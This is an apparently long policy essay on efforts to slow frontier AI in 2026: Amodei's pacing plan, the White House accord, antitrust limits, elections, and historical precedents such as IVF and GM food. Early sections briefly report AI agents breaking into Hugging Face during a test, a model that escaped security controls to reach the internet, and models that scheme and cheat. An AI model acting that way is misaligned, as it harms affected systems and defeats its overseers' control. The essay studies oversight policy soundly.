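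On July 23, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, cited the Hugging Face break-in when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Their bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in and eight days before OpenAI identified its models as the cause. The incident gave the sponsors a timely example for a bill they had already written, much as Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict.

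The bill also might not have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. Companies would have to report only certain serious events that happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing," and the agents were taking a test when they attacked.

The Hugging Face break-in was a more effective focusing event for people in the industry and in government than for voters, who still ranked AI low among their concerns that autumn. It hurt no one and did little economic damage, and few people outside the affected companies would have noticed it without an announcement. Three Mile Island also injured hardly anyone, but it led thousands of families to leave their homes.

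### What Amodei proposed

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had been asking for stricter rules before the incidents. In June he called for mandatory tests of whether new models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, escape human control, or automate AI research (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). He went further on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that companies had to make their models more capable at a slower rate so that safety work could keep up.

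Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was doing more of the work of building the next models, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months, a group of more capable agents that behaved as badly as those in the attack could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He did not show how he had arrived at those dates.

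Amodei had not supported the 2023 pause letter, and he still thought it had made little sense. In his view, the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He said that slowing down to study them would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models scheme and cheat in ways that researchers can study, so he expected that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

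His plan had three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order. Anthropic committed itself only to the first.

| Step | Who has to agree | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Give outside evaluators the access an employee has | Each company | Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to do so |
| Set common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | Companies in democratic countries, with help from their governments | Six US companies had promised safety controls, but no limits |
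| Coordinate with authoritarian governments, including China's | National governments | The White House had taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting incidents |

Under Amodei's proposal for "pacing", companies would have to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would have to confirm that they had done so. He specified that companies could still train models and make technical progress. He also wanted to preserve the United States' lead over China.

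Support from Amodei's rivals varied. Sam Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment, according to Stanciuc's *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026). Altman also said he would delay taking OpenAI public until at least 2027 because of safety concerns. That month OpenAI postponed training its most powerful models, after one of them got around security controls and reached the internet. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call for a slowdown. Elon Musk posted that he agreed with Amodei's concerns, which is weaker than promising to slow down his own company.

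### Why the government refused

President Trump answered the next day from his golf resort in Ireland. He said the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins," according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He conceded that "we can put guardrails," but thought that "negative forces" were predicting things that would not happen. On September 14 he called the warnings a hoax during a live phone call with Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, sells most of the chips that AI developers use. According to Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026), Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested rules that could bankrupt them.

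The administration had been willing to stop particular models. In June it blocked Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for a couple of weeks because it feared people could get around the models' safeguards against hacking. It had to use export control law because the United States has no AI safety law. The same month, Trump signed an order that let companies decide whether to submit new models for government review. The administration evidently objected to slowing the whole industry and to rules that would limit its own discretion, but not to every delay.

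Congressional leaders mostly objected to acting in a hurry. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the country would lose the race to China if Congress held "some sort of emergency session" to regulate AI. He preferred to let technology companies take the lead on safety. Garekar found that other leaders said something should be done but had no firm plan. The midterm elections were seven weeks away, which left little time to write and pass a complicated law even if the two parties had agreed on one.

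David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, wrote that if the companies' unreleased models were so frightening, he supported their decision to slow down, but they should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission." He was right that a single company can slow down without permission, but several companies that agree to slow down together may need it, which is why Amodei had asked for an exemption from antitrust law.

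### How antitrust law limits an agreed slowdown

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat an agreement among competitors to fix prices or limit output as illegal, whatever its benefits. They judge most other agreements by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed not to train a model above a certain size before 2028, a court could well view that as an agreement among competitors to limit output.

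Safety is a weak defense in antitrust cases. An association of American engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." The Court held that Congress had already decided in favor of competition, so companies could not justify restraining it by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

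In an even closer precedent, the Justice Department in 1969 accused the large American carmakers of having conspired since the 1950s to delay devices that reduce air pollution. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt. Their motive was the opposite of the one Amodei described, but a court would have to rely on his description. Companies that break antitrust law face fines that can reach $100 million or more, executives can go to prison, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

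The law still leaves several ways to slow down:

- A company can delay its own model and say so publicly. A rival can then do the same, provided each decides for itself.
- Companies can lobby together for a law that slows all of them. The law protects joint lobbying even when its purpose is to limit competition.
- Competitors can usually set common safety tests, as long as the tests don't become a cover for keeping out rivals or holding back products.
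- The Justice Department can state in advance that it does not intend to challenge a plan, though this does not stop customers or state attorneys general from suing.
- Congress can grant an exemption. The Defense Production Act, which Biden used to make AI companies report their largest training projects, already lets the government approve some voluntary agreements among companies and gives those companies a defense against antitrust claims.

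The last two depend on an administration that opposed the slowdown. Antitrust law is therefore an obstacle to the second step of Amodei's plan, but it doesn't explain why a company wouldn't slow down by itself. Competition is a better explanation, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't.

### The White House accord

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The company leaders were Amodei, Musk, Huang, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. As Mascellino explains, the accord calls for four layers of control over frontier models. Each company would monitor its models during training and use, including for unintended hacking. An internal team would check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor would check it again, and a committee of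 the company's board would oversee all of them.

These promises are more detailed than the ones companies made to the White House in 2023, and the language about hacking clearly reflects the summer's incidents. But the accord created no legal duties. It mentions that laws might eventually make sense. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing." The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, which antitrust law usually allows, but did not agree to limit the pace of development.

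Supporters and critics of regulation could both cite the accord in their favor. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start." Sacks wrote that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to promote working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

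Brockman signed at an awkward time for OpenAI. That day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the summer's break-ins, according to Basu. Trump also signed an order that day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The new term could cause confusion for supporters of the 2025 call to ban superintelligence, who use the word much more narrowly.

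### AI in the November elections

AI companies and their investors had been preparing for the midterm elections for more than a year. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman. It supported candidates from both parties who preferred a single national policy to differing state laws. Meta created its own super PACs for state elections.

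On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. The group belongs to a network founded by two former members of Congress, one from each party. The industry was as divided over elections as it had been over California's SB 1047.

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the state assembly and was running for Congress in Manhattan. It attacked him over his earlier job at Palantir, a data company, and the company's work for the immigration authorities. A voter who turned against Bores for this reason would have been voting on immigration rather than AI. Spending on such attacks can frighten legislators away from AI bills even if it doesn't change anyone's opinion of AI.

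Democrats won control of Congress on November 3, but there is little evidence that AI was the reason. The president's party nearly always loses House seats in midterm elections, and voters named the economy and the state of democracy as the country's most important issues far more often than anything else. AI had become a campaign issue, especially after Trump rejected a slowdown and Democratic candidates attacked him for it. But they also attacked him over prices and the war with Iran, so their victories don't show what voters thought of AI.

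Greg Abbott lost the Texas governor's race six weeks after he extended his pause on data centers, but his opponent had also promised a moratorium, so voters had no clear choice for or against restrictions. A convincing study would need to compare otherwise similar candidates who took different positions. That would be difficult because politicians tend to take positions they expect their voters to like.

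Whatever caused the result, from January 2027 Democrats can hold hearings, demand documents from companies, and refuse to schedule a vote on a bill that would bar states from regulating AI. Passing their own rules will be much harder, because they would need 60 votes in the Senate and then either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

### The delays announced on November 30

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on November 19 and raised $81 billion, the most of any company in history. More than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety, spoke to them. A few days earlier, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory.

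On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. The company would use the time to better protect its models against theft and make them behave more reliably as people intend. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

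News reports differed on what Anthropic had paused. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a halt to the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) and *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) described a delay in training, which leaves existing products on sale.

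Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay does slow Anthropic, which would otherwise have started sooner, but probably not to below its 2025 pace. After reviewing the company's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company that works at double its former speed but stops completely for six weeks of the year would still make as much progress in the other 46 weeks as it would have made in 92 weeks at the old speed.

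Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to improve future ones. Amodei proposed that a law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models.

The wait costs less time than its length suggests, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. Let w be the length of the wait in days, and let s be how many times faster research goes with the new model than with the old one. The time lost is then

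w × (1 − 1/s)

If the new model doubles the speed of research, a 14-day wait delays research by 7 days and a wait of 60 to 90 days delays it by 30 to 45. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a runaway process that goes through six generations of models. The 14-day rule would add about six weeks in total to such a process, and the longer wait would add six to nine months. If each model makes research many times faster, the delay approaches the full wait, but the 14-day rule would still add no more than 12 weeks.

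Häggström thinks this is hopelessly inadequate. He had compared Amodei's September plan to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 50, when the driver ought to stop. After reading the November offer, he changed the lower speed from 50 to 85. Amodei rejects stopping because he thinks it would be impossible and would let authoritarian states build advanced AI first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

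Altman and Brockman published their own essay later the same day. Lotz reported that they proposed shared safety standards and adjustable limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. They did not announce a new delay.

It is hard to say how much of this was a response to pressure. Neither the public nor any law forced it. The people with the most influence over Anthropic were probably its own researchers, several of whom had left or criticized it, and the wider community of safety specialists it hires from. Google's employees had similar influence over their company in 2018. The METR findings and the summer's incidents could also have persuaded Amodei without any pressure.

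### Whether the call was self-serving

Critics had made this charge since September. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was about to sell shares. The leader loses least if everyone slows at once. Sacks accused Amodei of "regulatory capture," meaning that Anthropic wanted rules to hold back newer competitors. He also thought the companies feared lawsuits if their products caused a serious cyberattack.

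Trump and Sacks both doubted the warnings, but their reasons contradict each other. Trump thought strict rules would ruin the companies that asked for them, while Sacks thought the rules would help those companies.

The details of Amodei's proposals count against the idea that he was seeking protection from competitors or lawsuits. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him arguing that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling," so states could mostly set stricter rules, and that a company that obeys the law should remain liable for harm it causes through carelessness. A company that mainly wanted protection would have asked for the opposite on both points. Anthropic also delayed its own training without waiting for its rivals to agree.

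The request for an antitrust exemption deserves more suspicion. An exemption broad enough to let companies agree on limits could also help them keep prices high or exclude new competitors. That risk would depend on how Congress wrote the exemption and whether officials supervised the agreements.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, so investors evidently did not expect the delay to cost the company much. They may have considered a six-week delay trivial or thought that more caution would reduce the risk of lawsuits. But the rise may have had little to do with the delay, because rumors had spread that weekend that Anthropic had found new ways to defeat encryption.

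Karpf's main objection is that the AI industry shouldn't be allowed to police itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine. Amodei replies that he agrees and wants laws that require testing. Until Congress passes one, though, Anthropic alone decides whether its six weeks were enough.

### What had changed by early December

The clearest change was inside the laboratories. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, October 2026) announced that six METR employees had received access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff. The company can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026) named four outside organizations, including METR, that would work inside the company within agreed limits. OpenAI can ask them to delay publication. These evaluators can warn the public about a dangerous model but can't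 stop it.

Federal regulators used existing law to investigate AI companies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which may include breaking a voluntary safety promise. Anthropic has said the inquiry could be expensive and could change how it designs its models.

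The government also tried to slow research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret. In early December The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work in the field. Both companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 5, 2026), they did not announce a pause but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against new attacks. Like the June action against Anthropic's models, the request concerned a specific security danger, not the general pace of AI.

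On November 30, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" in which countries would agree that people must always keep control of AI. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Burnham plans to pursue it when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He wants international principles before a British AI law, so the proposal does not yet bind any company.

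By early December, Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI or barred states from passing their own, and the California and New York laws still stood. Lotz reported growing calls in Washington for new restrictions, but the next Congress, which might consider them, had not yet taken office.

Companies kept releasing new models at least as quickly as before. On November 18 Google released its fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, by the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026). Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 the same month. Work on these models had begun before most of the autumn's promises, so their release dates are a poor test of whether the promises will matter. Any effect of Anthropic's delay will show in 2027, when the model it has not yet begun to train would have been ready.

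## Why pressure slows some technologies and not others

People who want to slow AI often point to technologies that the public has already slowed. Their argument runs like this:

1. Public pressure has stopped or slowed profitable technologies.
2. AI arouses similar worry.
3. Similar worry has similar effects.
4. Therefore, public pressure can slow AI.

One good precedent is enough to show that it is possible for pressure to slow AI development. Campaigners and investors need to know how likely that is, which depends on how closely the technologies that were slowed resemble AI and how many others spread despite similar worry.

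### Whether anyone gave up a large profit

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which somebody could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of possible harm to others. (AI Impacts is a research group that studies the future of AI.) Jeffrey Heninger, one of its researchers, examined geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, estimating how much value each offered and asking what prevented its use. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, drew out the lessons. The essay now has the title *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*

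One form of geoengineering would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates its direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and its worldwide benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. No country does it, and two attempts to run outdoor experiments since 2010 failed. Most climate scientists oppose geoengineering, so researchers struggle to get funding, and environmental groups campaign against individual experiments. Opponents object that nobody has shown it to be safe, but that is very hard to show without experiments.

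The worldwide benefit of trillions of dollars overstates the temptation for any one country, because most of that benefit would go to people who had not paid for it. Heninger estimated the net gain to a large country at around $10 billion a year, at most 1% of the worldwide figure. A coastal city could protect itself just as cheaply by building levees.

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. Korzekwa thought such trials might have brought Covid vaccines into use more than a month earlier and saved many thousands of lives, but the first Covid challenge trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines. The ethics boards that review trials get blamed if a volunteer dies but get little credit if a vaccine arrives early. Here too, it isn't clear that vaccine makers gave up much profit, since demand would not disappear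 within a month.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that the United States could save $16 billion a year by generating a fifth of its electricity from nuclear reactors instead of coal. The estimate assumes a saving of $20 on each of 800 million megawatt-hours, a fifth of the country's 4 billion. That saving requires lighter regulation and much cheaper construction, and it nearly disappears if the reactors replace natural gas. Korzekwa attributes a tenfold rise in American construction costs to safety oversight, a stronger claim than the research on those costs supports. Utilities stopped ordering reactors mainly because demand for electricity slowed.

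Korzekwa's biggest reason to doubt that these cases show strong resistance to temptation was that it is unclear who would have captured the value. He expected AI companies to capture more of their technology's value than reactor builders could. Genetically modified food is a better precedent for AI, because seed companies had products ready to sell and lost most of a lucrative market.

### How much difference protest made

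A technology can stall for reasons unrelated to protest. Charlie Harrison, who had taken part in several AI protests himself, tried to separate the two in a pair of studies. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, defined the influence of protest as

influence = P(restraint with protest) − P(restraint without protest)

where P is a probability. An influence of 40 percentage points could mean that protest raised the chance of restraint from 10% to 50%, or from 50% to 90%. These are some of his estimates:

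| Outcome | Influence of protest, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Britain's stricter emissions targets, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of a Harvard geoengineering experiment | 30–60 |
| Europe's halt to new GM approvals, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| President Reagan's move toward a nuclear freeze, 1980s | 20–40 |
| Germany's nuclear phase-out, from 2011 | 10–30 |
| National bans on CFCs (chemicals that damage the ozone layer), late 1970s | 5–25 |
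| Sweden's decision not to build nuclear weapons, 1960s | 1–15 |

The numbers are informed guesses, because Harrison spent only a few hours on most cases and nobody can observe what would have happened without the protests. The Harvard case has the clearest timing. In early 2021, Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people, objected to a test flight that would not even have released particles. About a month later, the project's advisory committee put the flight on hold. But Harvard had no sales to lose, and Harrison acknowledged that universities are probably more sensitive to public pressure than large companies.

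Harrison put far more work into his other study, *Go mobilize lessons from GM protests for pausing AI*, which draws on a survey of six historians and 70 to 80 hours of reading about genetically modified crops. It examines whether protest could bring about an American pause in AI development within about five years. Public concern and the press coverage of small protests encouraged him, but he still expected a pause to be hard to win, mainly because campaigners had no political allies comparable to Europe's Green parties.

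Harrison was also encouraged by his belief that AI companies were spending less on lobbying than biotechnology companies once had. He cited more than $140 million of biotechnology lobbying in the United States from 1998 to 2003, or about $23 million a year, and warned that AI companies might soon catch up. The super PAC Leading the Future alone started with commitments worth more than four years of lobbying at that rate. Campaign spending and lobbying differ, but the comparison no longer favors the protesters. His worry about allies is also out of date, since many Democratic politicians now support a slowdown.

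### In vitro fertilization, which spread anyway

Both AI Impacts and Harrison looked for technologies that people had restrained, so their collections can't show how often worry fails to restrain a technology. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, did roughly the opposite in his book *The Coming Wave*. He looked mostly at general-purpose technologies such as printing and electricity, and concluded that they always spread in the end. Harrison answered that this can take a long time. By Suleyman's own account, the Ottoman Empire had no printing press until 1727, and a far shorter delay might be enough to make AI safer.

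In vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors fertilize an egg outside the body and then place the embryo in the womb, is a useful test of whether pressure slows a technology. In a 1969 Harris poll, a majority of Americans thought producing "test-tube babies" was "against God's will," according to Reason's *From Yuck to Yippee*, and in the 1970s Congress considered outlawing IVF. In Britain, where Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe were developing the technique, the Medical Research Council refused to fund their work. *Robert Edwards*, a history of his research, describes the "almost visceral reactions" of the country's scientific and medical establishment.

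Pressure slowed IVF research in the United States. The federal government banned new grants for it in August 1975, and Time's *HEW panel urges lifting of U.S. ban on IVF research* reported that experiments had "virtually ceased" without the money. A federal ethics board found the research acceptable in a report that HEW, the health department of the time, published in 1979. But according to the Guttmacher Institute, the government disbanded the board the next year, before it had approved any projects, and this kept federal money out of the research.

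By then Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, had been born healthy in England in July 1978. Gallup interviewed 2,684 Americans within two weeks of her birth. Kiefer, in *Gallup Brain*, reports that 60% favored the procedure, 28% opposed it, and 53% would use it themselves if they could not otherwise have a child. The wording of the question somewhat favored IVF, because it gave childless couples as the reason for support and only unnaturalness as the reason for opposition. Some opponents remained furious, and *Use of in vitro fertilization* quotes an IVF pioneer's memory of a public hearing in Virginia that turned into "a shouting match." The first American IVF baby was born in Virginia in December 1981, and private clinics soon spread across the country.

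IVF now accounts for nearly one in 40 American births, according to *The New Abortion* (Fox and Ziegler, 2025), which explains why IVF's most likely opponents held back for decades. Anti-abortion groups objected to the destruction of embryos, but they struggled to argue against a technique for making babies and feared that trying would hurt their campaign against *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion. Abortion-rights groups worried that regulating IVF might lead to restrictions on abortion.

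After the Supreme Court overturned *Roe* in 2022, anti-abortion groups turned to IVF. In February 2024 Alabama's highest court ruled that frozen embryos count as children under state law. By then millions of people had benefited from IVF, and Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos* found that 82% of Americans considered it morally acceptable. Within three weeks of the ruling, Alabama's legislature passed a law to protect clinics.

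IVF shows that similar worries can affect technologies differently. People at first thought it was unnatural and dangerous, much as they later thought genetically modified food was. But IVF gave its users something they badly wanted, the birth of one healthy baby answered the main safety question, and the people best organized to oppose it were busy with another cause.

### How AI compares with the earlier cases

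At least as many people worry about AI as worried about genetically modified food, as far as such different polls can be compared. People have stayed worried as they have used AI more, whereas IVF became popular soon after it first worked. AI differs more from these technologies in who benefits from it and who can block it than in public opinion.

| | Nuclear power (US) | Recombinant DNA (1974) | GM food (Europe) | Geoengineering | IVF (US) | Frontier AI |
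|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who captures the benefit | Utilities, and everyone through cleaner air | Scientists, later companies | Seed companies and farmers | Everyone, so nobody in particular | Patients and clinics | Developers, investors and users |
| Substitutes | Coal and gas | Other experiments | Conventional crops | Levees, lower emissions | Few | Existing models |
| Rivalry between states | Weak for electricity | Weak | Trade disputes | Weak | Weak | Strong |
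| Physical sites | Few, large and fixed | A few laboratories | Fields, ports and shops | Test flights | Small clinics | Data centers, which companies can build elsewhere |
| Buyers open to pressure | Utilities that need state approval | None yet | Supermarkets | None | Hardly any | Some large customers |
| Allies in government | Some states and counties | The NIH | Five governments able to block approvals | Scientific advisers | Federal health officials | Many Democrats, some Republicans, not the president |
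| What the brake hit | Construction | Research, for a short time | Sale and planting | Research | Federally funded research | Some data centers, a little training |

With six cases and seven features, almost any theory will fit, so comparisons within a single case are more informative. Europeans accepted insulin made by genetically modified bacteria while rejecting genetically modified soybeans, which suggests that a benefit to the user matters a lot. France and West Germany had similar reactors and equally determined protesters, but only West Germany let opponents go to courts that could stop a plant. In both comparisons, what people would lose without the technology and who had the power to refuse it explain more than the level of alarm does.

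AI is unusual in combining large private gains with strong rivalry between states. No buyer of AI holds the position that supermarkets held in Europe. However, people would lose little by going without the next model as long as they can keep the one they have.

Korzekwa pointed out that nuclear power and AI also differ in how much slowing would be enough. Someone who fears nuclear waste will probably think two plants are about twice as bad as one, so blocking half the plants would achieve about half of what they want. But if a single AI system could endanger the whole world, a campaign that stopped most developers might still fail. He also noted that a reactor is easy to recognize from early in its construction, while a data center training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine.

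### How limits on use can slow development

A rule against selling or installing a technology can also slow its improvement, because manufacturers usually learn by producing. A common model of this is

C(x) = C₁ × x^(−b)

Here C₁ is the cost of the first unit, x is the number of units made so far, C(x) is the cost of the latest one, and b measures how quickly the makers learn. With b at about 0.32, each doubling of x cuts the cost by 20%. Suppose an industry has made 10 units and would normally reach a total of 160. After those four doublings, its costs would fall to 41% of their present level. If opposition stops it at 20 units, they fall only to 80%, so the product costs almost twice as much as it would have. The higher price then discourages buyers, which further reduces production and learning.

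Korzekwa thought this had happened to nuclear power, whose costs seemed to fall with experience until about 1970. But Eash-Gates and colleagues found that costs for American plants rose as total capacity grew, so the evidence is mixed. Builders seem to learn only when they repeat the same design under stable rules. AEI's *America's AI Future Rests on Nuclear Power* gives the example of the two newest reactors at Vogtle, where experience with the first made the second much cheaper.

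The effect may be weaker for AI. A company can train a new model, test it and use it in its own research without selling it to anyone. Anthropic restricted this internal use when it adopted its 14-day waiting period in November 2026. Korzekwa was unsure where testing ends and use begins, and whether the permitted use of safe systems would teach developers enough to build dangerous ones. A reader commenting on *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations* suggested that drug development is a better comparison than nuclear power, because drug research, like AI research, itself needs rules.

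Limits on use could still slow AI by reducing the money for it. Training a frontier model is very expensive, and investors pay for it because they expect future sales. A ban on using advanced models in hospitals, banks and government would lower the sales they expect. Such a ban would probably take longer to work than a limit on training, and it would do little to stop a company that already had the money.

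### What comparisons with nuclear technology can support

Writers on AI policy turn to nuclear history more than to most other precedents. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 studies, found through academic databases and web searches, that use this history to make recommendations about AI. Hatz argued that most of the studies don't depend on the two technologies being alike. This was a response to critics, who often dismiss the comparison because AI is software with many uses, while a nuclear weapon is a physical object with one.

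Some writers borrow concepts such as deterrence to describe competition over AI. Others use nuclear history as a warning. Toby Ord, for example, studied how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb, and concluded that AI companies should not leave safety work until the last moment in the hope that secrecy will protect their lead. Nuclear history can also make ambitious ideas respectable. In the years after the bombing of Hiroshima, American officials seriously proposed that an international body control all dangerous nuclear work.

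None of these uses supports a prediction that public pressure will slow AI. Most of the studies are about relations between governments, not protest, and we can't observe what would have happened without the protesters. Hatz also left out works that discuss the analogy without examining a nuclear case or recommending a policy. Her review is therefore better evidence of what the analogy has been useful for than of how often it misleads.

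### The race with China

President Trump's main objection to a slowdown is that the United States would lose the race to China. This objection holds only if China keeps going while America slows, if it catches up before the slowdown has done much good, and if falling behind is worse than the danger the slowdown reduces.

The first two conditions depend on how large the lead is and how much the leader slows. Let L be the lead in months, measured at the follower's pace, and let s be the leader's speed as a fraction of the follower's. If the follower keeps its pace, the lead lasts

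L / (1 − s) months

A country with a hypothetical eight-month lead would lose it in eight months if it stopped completely, in 16 months if it worked at half the follower's speed, and in 40 months if it worked at 80% of that speed. The race is therefore a strong argument against a long halt by one country, but a much weaker one against a modest slowdown. Theft of a model could erase the lead at once, however fast the leader was working. A follower that learns by copying the leader would also slow down when the leader did.

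An agreement between rivals would remove the problem, and rivals have reached such agreements before. In 1987, after years of mass protest in the West, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a whole class of nuclear missiles. Harrison estimated that the protests had only a 5 to 15 point influence on the treaties of that period. According to a study by Boudreaux and colleagues in Hatz's review, the Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946 because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Limits on the spread of nuclear weapons came later, when both sides were vulnerable and stood to gain. Dario Amodei wants a slowdown that preserves the American lead over China, which gives Chinese leaders the same reason to refuse.

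Each side would also need to check that the other was complying. Mauricio Baker, in another study Hatz covers, argues that inspectors could do this by tracking advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and counting them would not help once somebody had published or stolen a finished model. But the small number of suppliers lets governments control chips in a way they cannot control software.

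### Obstacles at home

A few companies and their investors would bear most of the cost of an AI slowdown, and they have the money to fight it. But because there are so few companies, they are easier to regulate than thousands of farmers or clinics. Three companies held about half the market for genetically modified seed in the late 1990s, and European campaigners still beat them. The AI companies are also divided over regulation, which weakens them, according to Culpepper.

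Customers are harder to organize against AI than against modified soybeans. Harrison expected boycotts to fail because people use AI for so many things, often for free, and because developers were not relying on quick profits. OpenAI, for example, had lost $540 million in 2022 while developing ChatGPT. The argument about profits is less convincing now that Anthropic has public shareholders who follow its sales. Campaigners also don't have to ask people to give up the AI they use, since a limit on training would apply to models that nobody has tried yet. Like European farmers who had never planted modified crops, people may have little reason to defend a model they have never used.

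AI may move too fast for legislatures. New York's RAISE Act takes effect 19 months after legislators first passed it, and companies can release many new models in that time. But officials can act quickly when they already have the power, as the Trump administration did when it blocked two Anthropic models. If a law gave an agency standing authority to delay a model after a failed test, legislators would not have to vote on each one.

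Protesters who chant "slow down" leave officials to work out what to require. But a vague slogan lets illustrators and people who fear extinction march together, and specialists can meanwhile write the precise demand, such as Amodei's proposed waiting period for much stronger models. Harrison advised campaigners to talk less about probabilities of disaster and more about injustice, such as company leaders who admit the danger but carry on. Anger at a villain probably brings out more people than a risk estimate, but it could also alienate worried employees at AI companies, who have been among the most effective sources of pressure on their employers.

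The growing gap between Democrats and Republicans makes a lasting law harder to pass, since a new majority could repeal it. But opponents of genetically modified food benefited greatly from the support of political parties, and a cause that both parties support may not be a priority for either. Democrats can act through state governments while a Republican is president, provided Congress does not preempt state laws.

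The most active opponents may also have chosen the wrong target, since a company that loses one data center site can train its models elsewhere. But every frontier developer needs computing power, and a shortage of approved sites could eventually limit how much they have. Local opposition can also grow into a wider movement. As AI Impacts notes, residents defeated a planned reactor at Bodega Bay, California, in the early 1960s, years before a national movement against nuclear power existed. Data center opponents are already better organized than those residents were, although most of them are not campaigning against AI itself.
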